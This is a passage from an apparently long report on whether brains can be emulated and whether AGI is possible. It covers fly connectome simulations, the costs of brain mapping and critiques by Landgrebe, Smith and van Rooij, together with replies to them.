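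The critics are right about the video. Shiu's original study tested the model by shuffling its connections, which stopped it from working. The demonstration included no such test, but Eon could run one on the virtual fly and report whether it still finds food. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly is not a full copy and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. The 2024 predictions remain good evidence that a fly's wiring contains a lot of information about its behaviour, and adding a body did not make that evidence stronger or weaker.

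### A brain that cannot learn

The connection strengths in Shiu's model never change, and Eon used the model as it was. Andregg acknowledges that the virtual fly cannot form long-term memories. A real fly that receives an electric shock along with a certain smell later avoids that smell, because the experience has altered synapses in a brain region called the mushroom body. Repeating the same shock would not change how the virtual fly responds.

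A model without plasticity can therefore match an animal's reactions at one moment, but not how experience changes them over the animal's life. It may still contain some of what the original fly learned before its brain was scanned, since learning can change the number and size of synapses. To keep learning, the model would need rules for how each type of synapse changes. A connectome doesn't contain these rules, because it records the synapses at a single moment.

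Researchers have begun to work out such rules for single circuits. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe a study that combined a connectome of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other data to model how that region learns to predict sensory signals.

### Adding the nerve cord

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in September, maps a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The map contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. According to Januszewski and Jain, it has more neurons than any earlier brain map. Another group had published a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord in June.

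A simulation that includes the nerve cord can follow signals most of the way from the senses to the muscles. Measured wiring could then replace Eon's hand-made link between brain and body, though researchers would still have to work out how much force each motor neuron produces.

Within days, hobbyists had posted videos of the male connectome playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) looked at the code behind several of them. The Beat Saber fly had been trained on a single song, couldn't play any other, and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program could have learned the task with almost any network underneath. Getting an unaltered connectome to control a body through its own senses is still an unsolved problem.

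### Fish and mice

Larval zebrafish have about 100,000 neurons and are transparent, so microscopes can record activity in most of the brain at once. In 2025 Jan-Matthis Lueckmann and colleagues released ZAPBench, a benchmark built from recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in one fish. It scores programs on how well they predict the fish's brain activity over about the next half minute, but a program can score well without reproducing the brain's mechanisms. Google researchers and colleagues have since released a preliminary dataset that contains both the activity and the wiring of a single fish. Such paired datasets are extremely rare, and researchers need them to learn how wiring produces activity.

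A mouse has about 70 million neurons. Andreas Tolias and colleagues, now at Stanford University, recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching film clips and trained a neural network to predict how each of those neurons would respond. Their 2025 paper calls the network a "digital twin" of the visual cortex. The network also predicted responses to kinds of images it had not been trained on, such as moving dots. The team plans to extend the method to other brain areas and to primates, and Tolias expects that digital twins of at least parts of the human brain will be built.

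Tolias's model is useful because scientists can try millions of images on it and then test the most interesting ones on real mice. But its artificial neurons don't correspond to the cells and synapses between the eye and the cortex, and it can't predict what the mouse will do. A human version built the same way would simulate the recorded neurons without emulating a brain.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

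The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, and said in 2009 that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. In 2015 the project published a model of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. The team had measured the shapes and electrical behaviour of many cells, but not the wiring of that piece of tissue. They filled the space with copies of the measured cells and inferred the synapses from where the cells' branches came close together. The model reproduced several patterns of activity seen in experiments.

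Markram also led the early planning of the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and received about €600 million. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising its aims and management. The project later focused on brain atlases and shared computing tools and did not simulate a human brain in any detail.

Sebastian Seung, one of the leaders of FlyWire, complained that these efforts had no criterion of success. This is a serious fault, because a model with thousands of adjustable values can match some known brain rhythms and still be wrong about almost everything else. If the builders don't say in advance which results would count as failure, a larger simulation is evidence only of more computing power. Shiu's fly model has far simpler neurons than Blue Brain's, but we have learned more from it about whether brains can be simulated, because it made many predictions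 that experiments could have contradicted.

### Digital twins of people

Some medical researchers now build "digital twins" of individual patients' brains. Models reported in 2026 divide the brain into 90 regions and describe the average activity of each with a few equations. The researchers use one kind of scan to estimate how strongly the regions are connected, then adjust the equations until the model's activity resembles the activity seen in another scan of the same person. Such a model might help a doctor predict how a seizure will spread.

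The regions contain more than a hundred million neurons each, on average. Two people could have the same average activity in all 90 regions but know different languages, because what they know depends on connections *within* the regions. The digital twins belong near the top of Sandberg and Bostrom's list of levels, where models leave out individual neurons. Each twin uses one patient's scans but contains none of that patient's memories.

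### What it would take to measure a brain

Zanichelli and colleagues consider lack of data a more fundamental limit on today's models than hardware. (Shiu, one of the five authors, owns shares in Eon.) They estimate that mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. The last column of the table applies the $100 figure to whole nervous systems.

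| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | Neurons recorded at once | Mapping cost at $100 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 300 | All | About half | $30,000 |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | Most of the brain | $10 million |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 (brain) | All | Tens of thousands | $14 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% | About 1 million | $7 billion |
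| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth | Tiny samples, in hospital patients | $8.6 trillion |

The mouse and human figures could be too low, because mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. But prices are falling as AI takes over tracing neurons through the images and correcting mistakes. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* puts the labour for the male fly map at 44 person-years. At the same rate per neuron, a mouse brain would take about 19,000 person-years and a human brain about 23 million, so neither is practical without much better automation. Storage is another obstacle, because images of a whole mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill about a billion gigabytes, and those of a human brain more than 2,000 times as much. Compression can shrink such files up to 128-fold.

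Recording a brain's activity is harder to scale up than mapping its structure. Researchers can take years to slice and photograph a dead brain, but they have to record a living one while it works, without damaging it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose learning from worms, fish and flies how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, then using what they learn to predict behaviour in mammals, where only the structure can be mapped in full.

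This plan is sensible, but the rules may not carry over from flies to mammals. Mineault notes that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring largely determines what each circuit does, whereas learning shapes much of the mammalian cortex. A method that works on flies may therefore have been tested mainly on the circuits whose function is easiest to infer from a wiring map.

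### What neuroscientists expect

The plan also depends on a preserved brain containing the information that matters. In a survey published in 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked 312 neuroscientists about this. Gizmodo reported that they included both memory specialists and general neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, but they didn't agree on which physical features someone would have to measure, or in how much detail.

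The median respondent gave a 40% chance that a preserved brain could in theory yield a whole brain emulation. That is far from a consensus, but many neuroscientists take the possibility seriously. Experts on memory were not clearly more or less optimistic than the others about extracting memories from a brain's structure. The median dates for a first emulation were about 2045 for *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. These dates are guesses, as nobody has yet emulated the brain of any species and few of the respondents build emulations themselves.

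## Can a living brain be captured in a mathematical model?

Biologists have had a map of the worm's nervous system for 40 years but still can't supply the numbers that a faithful simulation would need. Landgrebe and Smith think nobody can ever finish making such measurements. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) and a paper of October 2026, they argue that nobody can ever produce an adequate mathematical model of the human brain, and that AGI is therefore impossible.

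They accept much that other critics deny. They are strict materialists, so they don't think intelligence involves anything non-physical. They also grant that a computer could calculate a brain's behaviour if someone fully understood how the brain worked. But they deny that anyone can obtain the equations, the parameters and the starting conditions. In this report's terms, they hold that the model is unavailable and will stay so.

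This is also their main objection to Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. To apply the principle to a brain, someone would have to specify the forces among roughly 10²⁶ particles, their combined quantum state at one moment, and everything the brain exchanges with its surroundings. Nobody will ever do that. But water flowing through a pipe can be modeled without tracking every particle, and the objection succeeds only if no such coarser description works for the brain.

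Landgrebe and Smith try to establish this with a theory of complex systems. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, lists the seven features that their book attributes to such systems. The parts change over time, and different kinds of part interact in different ways. Several physical forces act at once. Energy flows through the system, so it doesn't settle down, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. The system is also chaotic and non-ergodic. A thunderstorm has most of these features, and weather programs simulate thunderstorms usefully but imperfectly. The 2026 paper relies mainly on non-ergodicity.

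### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. One person who rolls a fair die 10,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 10,000 people who roll once each. For a quantity *X* that changes with time *t*, the condition is

lim (*T* → ∞) (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*]

The left side is the average over time within one history, and the right side is the average over all possible histories. If the two differ, the process is non-ergodic for that quantity. Suppose someone tosses a coin once, writes down 0 or 1, and copies that number every day forever. Each history averages either 0 or 1, but the average over all histories is ½.

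Landgrebe and Smith borrow a less obvious example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average growth factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so wealth grows by an average of 5% per round. A player who starts with $100 and plays two rounds ends up with $225, $90, $90 or $36, all equally likely. The mean is $110.25, which matches 5% growth per round, but the typical result is $90. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so the typical growth factor per round is √0.9, or about 0.949.

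The gap widens quickly. After 100 rounds the mean is about $13,150, while the median player has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few huge winners account for nearly all of the mean.

### From the gamble to the training sample

A program can simulate this gamble in a few lines. Each round, it picks a random number and multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. If it does this for a million imaginary players, it will reproduce the typical loss, the 14% who come out ahead and the occasional fortune. Neither the program nor anyone else can predict what a particular player will have after 100 rounds. Non-ergodicity makes the average over all players a bad forecast for any one of them, but it doesn't make the process hard to simulate.

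Non-ergodicity doesn't even prevent someone from learning the rules by watching a single player. Although the player's wealth is non-ergodic, the multipliers are ergodic, so after a few hundred rounds an observer will have seen 1.5 and 0.6 about equally often. Those two multipliers and their frequencies are the whole model. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example is too simple to generalise, because real complex systems lack such recurring patterns. That may be true, but then the obstacle is the lack of patterns, and showing that a system is non-ergodic does not show that it lacks them.

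The next step of their argument concerns machine learning. A learning program adjusts itself to reduce its average error on a set of *n* examples:

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the program's answer to example *i*, *y*ᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ is a penalty for the difference. A low average error on the examples guarantees good performance on later cases only if those cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so later cases will always include some that the training examples didn't represent. They conclude that nobody can adequately sample human behaviour.

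They are right that the world keeps producing new situations, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean the program will fail. Someone who learned addition on three-digit numbers can add nine-digit ones, because the same rule covers both. Six weeks after they published their prediction that language models would be unable to cope with sequences absent from the training data, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, as Williams reported. No training set could have contained that proof, because nobody had found one before.

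People also learn from small and unrepresentative samples. A child learns to talk from a few dozen people in one town, and at forty may do a job that didn't exist when they were at school. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, and even define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to new situations without preparation. So at least one physical system learns to behave competently in a non-ergodic world from limited experience, and the limits of sampling can't by themselves stop a machine from doing the same. To rule out machine intelligence, Landgrebe and Smith need some further property of brains that no machine could copy.

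The builders of an emulation would copy the brain's structure, so the emulation need not learn from a sample of behaviour. The builders of the fly model, for example, took its wiring from a connectome, and the model predicted reactions it had never been trained on.

### One particular brain, or any working one

Landgrebe and Smith also object that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one trajectory and could not predict an open environment. That is true, but the original brain can't predict its environment either. Simon points out that people who don't know next month's weather pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. People don't "cope" with the world if that means doing as well as someone who had accurate models of the weather, the stock market and elections. If coping means getting by with rules of thumb, nobody has shown that a computer couldn't do the same.

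Simon grants, for the sake of argument, that no model could predict every choice a particular person will make. This rules out a perfect replica of that person, but not a simulated brain that behaves as a human brain might, just as a program can generate a realistic hurricane without predicting which houses a real one will hit. Simulations of chaotic brain activity should also be judged by whether they are realistic, rather than by whether they predict a particular brain's activity exactly.

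Simon also compares artificial intelligence to 1980s drum machines, which could not match the fine timing of human drummers but still made music. The comparison is a good defence of AGI but is less useful for brain simulation, since a machine could be intelligent without resembling a brain.

### "Cannot" and "cannot yet"

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) objects that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility without proving it mathematically. Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, notes that their book says complex systems don't fit any *known* type of mathematical model. That leaves open whether an unknown type would fit.

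Rapaport distinguishes a logical "cannot" from an epistemic one, which means only that nobody currently knows how to do something. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the logical kind and give the halting problem as an example. But Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that a solution to that problem existed, whereas Landgrebe and Smith survey existing methods and find them all inadequate. They also say that modelling complex systems would take a bigger breakthrough than the invention of calculus, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such a breakthrough. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

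Rapaport also responds to the book's claim that inexact predictions are not good enough for a machine meant to replace people in complex tasks. He argues that people are inexact too, and that every useful model leaves things out, including people's mental models. A self-driving car doesn't have to avoid every accident to be better than a human driver, and an AGI only has to fall somewhere within the range of human ability.

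Landgrebe and Smith have replied that they never demanded perfection. They think nobody can model, at any level of exactness, how even a parrot masters an unfamiliar situation. This fairly describes neuroscience today, but the limit is still epistemic.

Rapaport compares their argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, when a rocket would do. Emulating a brain is indeed only one possible route to AGI, but neither the success of another route nor the mere possibility of new mathematics would make a brain model easier to obtain.

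### Measuring a brain in its surroundings

Landgrebe and Smith describe a real practical difficulty, though they haven't shown that it is permanent. Mapping a human brain's wiring at recent prices would cost trillions of dollars, and the wiring is only part of what a simulation needs.

Combining measurements from many people would help with some of this. The properties of a type of ion channel are probably similar enough between people that a model could use the same values for everyone. But the connections between individual neurons hold much of what a person has learned, and averaging them across people would probably destroy that information.

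One way around this is to simulate an infant's brain and let it learn. Rapaport mentions Turing's 1950 suggestion that a thinking machine might have to grow up as a child does. Such a simulation would need less data about any individual, but its builders would have to know the rules by which brains develop and learn, which are among the things neuroscientists understand least.

Landgrebe and Smith are also right that a brain is not a closed system. It exchanges signals, chemicals and energy with the body, and would not work normally for long without them. A simulation has to reproduce these exchanges, but it doesn't need a model of the whole world. Everything a person sees reaches the brain through two optic nerves, each with about a million fibres. An emulation connected to a robot could get its visual signals from cameras, and the real world would then provide new situations without anyone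 having to model them. The body's chemistry would be harder to replace, because hormones reach the brain through the blood and act on many types of cell at once.

### Uses that no list contains

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) argues that a program could not respond to something its designers had never thought of, even if it had cameras and a body. The argument is about affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to a creature with goals. An engine block, for example, can drive a car, form the chassis of a tractor, hold wine bottles in its cylinders, weigh down papers or crack coconuts. Nobody could list all its uses in advance, and nobody can deduce from its use as a paperweight that it will crack a coconut.

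According to Roli and colleagues, an algorithm can work only with the objects, properties and relations that its programmers supplied, explicitly or implicitly. It can combine these in new ways but can't add to them. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and whose only tool is an engine block it has been using as a paperweight. Moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp, but it couldn't tell that these properties matter and the block's position doesn't. If success depends on several such discoveries, none of which opens the coconut by itself, the robot can't tell whether it is getting closer.

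Organisms escape this problem, they say, because they must keep rebuilding themselves to stay alive, which gives them needs and makes some things matter to them. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) also names self-manufacture as a fundamental difference between organisms and algorithms. *Naturalizing relevance realization* extends the argument to cognition in general. An organism must work out what is relevant before it can reason about a problem, and the paper argues that no formal procedure can fully capture how it does this. Roli and colleagues conclude that some behaviour of organisms is not Turing-computable.

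The conclusion doesn't follow, because a simulation doesn't need a list of uses. A program given the shape, weight and hardness of an engine block and a coconut can calculate what happens when one hits the other, even if its code doesn't contain the word "nutcracker". A brain simulation would likewise track neurons and synapses, not ideas. When a person looks at an engine block and thinks of cracking the coconut with it, their neurons fire in some pattern, and a program that simulated that activity closely enough would send the same commands to the hands.

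At that level, a new idea doesn't add new kinds of components. A person's body makes its proteins from the same set of about 20,000 genes, no matter what the person invents. Roli and colleagues offer no evidence that neurons or molecules do something no algorithm can simulate, which they would need to show that the behaviour is uncomputable.

Roli and colleagues consider the objection that machine learning finds patterns nobody programmed in. They answer that the designers still choose the data and the measure of success. That is true, but people didn't choose their own measure of success either. Evolution made hunger unpleasant, and people still find new uses for things. Roli and colleagues also concede that someone can always extend a formal model to cover a newly discovered behaviour, though they think the process would never end. To model one person, it wouldn't have to go on forever,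 because a person's life is finite.

They also claim that an algorithm's output depends entirely on its input, with no internal history behind it. One reply in *Thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is that a language model's weights record its training and its context holds its recent past. This refutes the claim about history, but a stored record still differs from a body that repairs itself.

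A program can also represent self-maintenance, at least in a very simple form. In *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) discuss Bittorio, a ring of simulated cells that follow a fixed rule. Bittorio responds to only some disturbances and keeps its organisation as it changes. It is a computable example of the kind of closed organisation that is the basis of autonomy according to enactivists, who trace cognition to the way living things sustain themselves. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands don't claim that Bittorio has experience, and they leave open whether some cognition is non-algorithmic. A fuller simulation could include a body whose blood sugar falls unless it eats. It could then learn which things around it restore the level, without a programmer having listed them as food.

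## Is building a human-like mind an intractable problem?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain a model of the mind. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, grants that thinking may be a form of computation and that a program for it may exist. But she and several colleagues say they have proved that machine learning cannot find such a program in a realistic amount of time.

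### Why brains must compute tractable functions

Van Rooij (2008) argues in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* that whatever people's minds compute must be tractable, because brains are finite and have limited resources for computation. For example, a neuron needs at least a millisecond or so between spikes, and people can recognise a friend's face in under half a second, so the brain has time for at most a few hundred steps in a row. Billions of neurons work at once, but even they couldn't finish in time if the amount of computation doubled with every extra face a person knew, since most people know thousands.

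The thesis depends on what "tractable" means. Most cognitive scientists define it as solvable in polynomial time, which gives what van Rooij calls the P-Cognition thesis. Van Rooij considers this too strict, because a problem that takes exponential time in general can still be easy whenever one feature of it stays small. Van Rooij's doctoral thesis, *Tractable cognition*, therefore proposes the FPT-Cognition thesis, which replaces polynomial time with fixed-parameter tractability.

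Suppose a host has invited 1,000 people to a party and then learns that some pairs of them are feuding. Can the host avoid every feud by dropping at most ten guests? There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups of ten, and checking them all at a billion groups a second would take about eight million years.

A much better method starts with any feuding pair. One of the two has to go, so the method tries dropping each in turn, and in both cases picks another feuding pair from those that remain. After ten rounds there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lists of dropped guests to consider. With 5,000 feuds, the whole search takes roughly ten million steps, or a hundredth of a second. Doubling the number of feuds only doubles the work. But if the host may drop 100 guests, there could be 2¹⁰⁰ lists, and the search could take 40 trillion years.

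A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in at most

*f*(*k*) × *n*ᶜ

steps, where *n* is the size of the input, *c* is a constant, and *f* depends only on the parameter *k*. In the party problem, *k* is the number of guests the host may drop and *f*(*k*) is about 2ᵏ. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) points out that even exponential growth in *k* does little harm if *k* is guaranteed to be small. The FPT-Cognition thesis requires this of the problems that minds solve.

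Without a limit on *k*, the party problem is NP-hard. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give us one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nearly all computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

*Tractability and the computational mind* reviews research on how people sort things into categories, understand sentences and reason about one another. It describes several cases in which P-Cognition fails but the fixed-parameter version works. In one case of social reasoning, however, the tasks that seem hardest for people are not the computationally hardest. Tractability therefore limits theories of the mind but does not fully predict what people find difficult.

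### Intractable theories of tractable brains

Slides by van Rooij (2018) list more than a dozen theories of belief, planning, decision-making, language and vision that appear to be intractable as stated. According to one traditional theory, for example, people choose the combination of actions with the best expected outcome. Someone with 30 yes-or-no decisions would have to compare about a billion combinations, and someone with 60 would have to compare about a billion billion.

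Taken literally, the theory implies that people do in seconds what no known computer could do. It is far more likely that the theory is wrong about what people compute, or that people face only easy cases. Van Rooij, Evans and colleagues, in *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, use models of analogy to look for restrictions on the input that would make such theories tractable. Assuming that people only approximate the best answer may not make a theory tractable, because for some problems even a rough approximation is NP-hard.

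None of this makes a brain hard to simulate, because the amount of computation a neuron-level simulation needs depends on the number of neurons and the time simulated, not on what the neurons are computing. If a real brain plans a holiday in an hour, the program needs to simulate only an hour of activity. If some theory of planning were proved intractable, we would have reason to doubt the theory but no reason to expect the simulation to slow down.

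### Running a mind and finding one

Finding the right program is a separate problem from running it. Someone who knows the code can open a lock with 20 number dials in seconds, but a thief who tried one code a second could need three trillion years. Likewise, a brain runs a mind in real time, but that doesn't show that anyone could discover a program that does the same.

Engineers might try to build a human-like mind by designing a program by hand, training one on examples, or imitating evolution. Designing one by hand might require them to understand how people think. *How hard is cognitive science?* treats the scientist's task as a computational problem: given observations of a system's behaviour, infer a process that could plausibly have produced it. The paper proves that several versions of this problem are intractable, and that some are even uncomputable. One difficulty is that many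 different processes can produce the same behaviour. For example, you can't tell from a sorted list of names which sorting method produced it.

### Leaving the difficulty to evolution

Some theories avoid intractability by proposing that the mind solves only easy problems. One describes thinking as an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules of thumb. Another divides the mind into many specialised modules that each use little information. A third, resource rationality, holds that people make the best use of limited time and computing power. According to all three, evolution found the right rules or modules.

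Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that this merely relocates the problem. They describe evolution's task as a search for a mental architecture *C* that does well enough on average in a set *S* of situations:

(1/|*S*|) Σ *m*(*C*(*p*(*s*)), *s*) ≥ *v*

Here *p*(*s*) is how the creature perceives situation *s*, *C*(*p*(*s*)) is the action it takes in response, *m* is the score for that action, from 0 to 1, and *v* is the lowest acceptable average score. The architecture must also stay within a resource limit.

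Rich and colleagues show that this search is NP-hard using a technique called reduction, which they explain with a story. A parent has a complicated schedule to arrange, and a child likes colouring maps so that no neighbouring areas match. If the parent could quickly turn any scheduling problem into a map, and the coloured map back into a schedule, then an easy method of colouring would also be an easy method of scheduling. Scheduling is NP-hard, so colouring must be too. Rich and colleagues do the same with a puzzle that amounts to splitting people into teams of three, using only trios from an approved list. They translate it into the evolution of a toolbox, of a set of modules, and of a resource-rational mind. An efficient way to evolve any of these in every possible environment would therefore solve the puzzle efficiently.

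The traditional theory passes this test because a short, fixed program can try every combination of actions and choose the best, so little would have to evolve. But running that program would be intractable for the creature.

Rich and colleagues argue that these limits apply to evolution too, even though it doesn't set out to solve anything. They treat evolution as random mutation and selection, and argue that random search is also subject to the limits. This relies on a second unproved but widely believed conjecture, that access to random numbers doesn't make NP-hard problems tractable.

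The objection to the three theories is sound, since saying "evolution did it" doesn't explain how evolution could. But the proofs concern a method that would work in *every* environment, including ones whose rewards encode a team-sorting puzzle. Evolution had to succeed in only one environment, and it did produce human brains. Rich and colleagues themselves suggest that the world may be "friendly", meaning that it tends to present problems creatures can solve.

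Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto takes this argument further in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). If producing creatures with human-level language is an intractable problem, and evolution is an ordinary physical process, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. We can't rule out such luck, because only planets where it happened would have anyone to wonder about it. A simpler explanation is that the problem evolution faced wasn't intractable. Solving it may still have taken enormous resources, since evolution had a whole planet to work with for about four billion years. Repeating a search of that size could be infeasible for engineers even if the problem is tractable.

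### The Ingenia theorem

The best-known claim that building a human-like mind is intractable comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, trying to build a human-like AI by machine learning under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw any number of examples from a distribution *D*, which pairs situations with things people might do in them. A string of up to *n* bits describes each situation.

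They call Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning. Given a limit *K* on the length of the program, Ingenia must find a program *A* for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains those that a person might show in situation *s*. The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour chosen at random would be human-like. The last term, ε(*n*), is a small margin that may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some inverse polynomial, such as 1/*n*².

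This is a very low bar. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, of which ten are human-like in any situation, so a random choice succeeds 1% of the time. If situations are *n* = 100 digits long and the margin over chance is 1/*n*², Ingenia's program has to succeed only 1.01% of the time. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program reliably, as long as the chance of finding one, like the margin, shrinks no faster than the inverse of a polynomial in *n*.

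Van Rooij and colleagues make several other concessions. They assume that the data contain no errors or bias, and that Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also assume that a suitable program exists and may be quick to run, so any difficulty lies entirely in finding it. They require only that Ingenia's programming language can express simple neural networks or logic circuits.

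The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples, each pairing a string *x* of *n* binary digits with a single digit *y*. It is guaranteed that either some efficient program of at most a given length always predicts *y* correctly from *x*, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. With strings of 100 digits, "noticeably better" might mean correct more than 50.1% of the time. The task is to decide which is true, and the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard.

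Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. It would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each string *x* as a "situation" and each digit *y* as the "human" behaviour. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so chance is 50%.
2. Run Ingenia's method on the examples, with the same limit on program length.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples and record how often it is right.
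4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, Ingenia's method will find a program that beats chance within a reasonable number of attempts. If no program of that length beats chance, the method can't produce one. The method's result therefore almost always gives the right answer to Perfect-vs-Chance. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so Ingenia's fast method cannot exist.

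Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call such systems "decoys", which look human in casual tests but are wrong in exponentially many situations. They say building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because an efficient way to make the pieces and join them would be an efficient way to make the whole mind.

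In 2026 van Rooij and Olivia Guest, also at Radboud, restated the result for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. They write that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. They say AI may mimic people on narrow, well-defined tasks, but not across everything people do. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that even astronomical resources would not get technology companies close.

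### Arbitrary data and human data

The "situations" and "behaviours" in the reduction come from Perfect-vs-Chance and need not have anything to do with people. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves say that this problem has "no special connection to human cognition". *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies this as the proof's central flaw. It appeared in 2026 in the same journal as the theorem.

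The informal argument is about a distribution of human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that works for any distribution an efficient process can generate. Ingenia could have a method that learns human behaviour well but fails on Hirahara's examples. That method wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so it wouldn't contradict the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no efficient method can learn every pattern an efficient process could produce, and computer scientists have accepted something close to that since the 1980s.

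Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, speakers mostly follow grammar, and the scenes people respond to contain edges, surfaces and objects. A learning method can exploit these regularities through its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional neural networks, for example, apply the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image, so they learn well from photographs but are poorly suited to many other kinds of data.

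Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would prove that learning to label the photographs in ImageNet is intractable, although neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The proof uses no fact about human behaviour, so one could replace "human-like behaviour" in it with "correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet".

Intractability concerns how difficulty grows with size, so a defender of the theorem could answer that success on photographs of one size doesn't show what happens as they get larger. But Guerzhoy's second example, learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint, is easy at any size, and the same substitution would "prove" it intractable. The defence would also mean that the theorem doesn't rule out success at the size of human life, since that is a single size too.

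If the theorem applied to real human behaviour, it would also seem to imply that children can't learn that behaviour. Ingenia may use any method, and a child's brain is a physical system that turns several years' experience of other people into human-like behaviour. Evolution gave children a head start, but the theorem doesn't exclude methods that have one.

Someone might repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms, such as cryptographic hash functions, are believed to scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could learn to predict the output from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people would need pen and paper to follow such algorithms. The task might become easy to learn if the data included their written working, and it would be artificial if the data left it out. An AI that couldn't guess the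 output of such an algorithm would be no less human-like, because people can't guess it either.

Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij has stressed one restriction on *D*, that an efficient process must be able to generate it. This excludes some distributions but still allows data in which people utter random strings of letters. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* repeats the theorem's conclusion without discussing Guerzhoy's objection. To answer that objection, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that the hard cases occur within it.

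### What worst-case hardness says about one target

A proof that a problem is NP-hard shows that no efficient algorithm solves *every* case of it, assuming P ≠ NP. Guerzhoy illustrates the limits of such proofs with satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some set of yes-or-no choices meets every condition on a list. The problem is NP-hard in general, but an efficient algorithm exists if each condition involves only two choices. Knowing that satisfiability is NP-hard is therefore not enough to tell whether a particular list is hard.

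Worst-case hardness describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, so it doesn't apply to a single fixed target. If one particular program would behave like a human being, then a very short computation "finds" it by printing it out. Nobody knows what to print, but that ignorance doesn't show how work grows with input size. When a theory of thinking implies that people do something intractable, van Rooij's own approach is to ask which restrictions on the input would make it tractable. This suggests asking the same about learning from human data.

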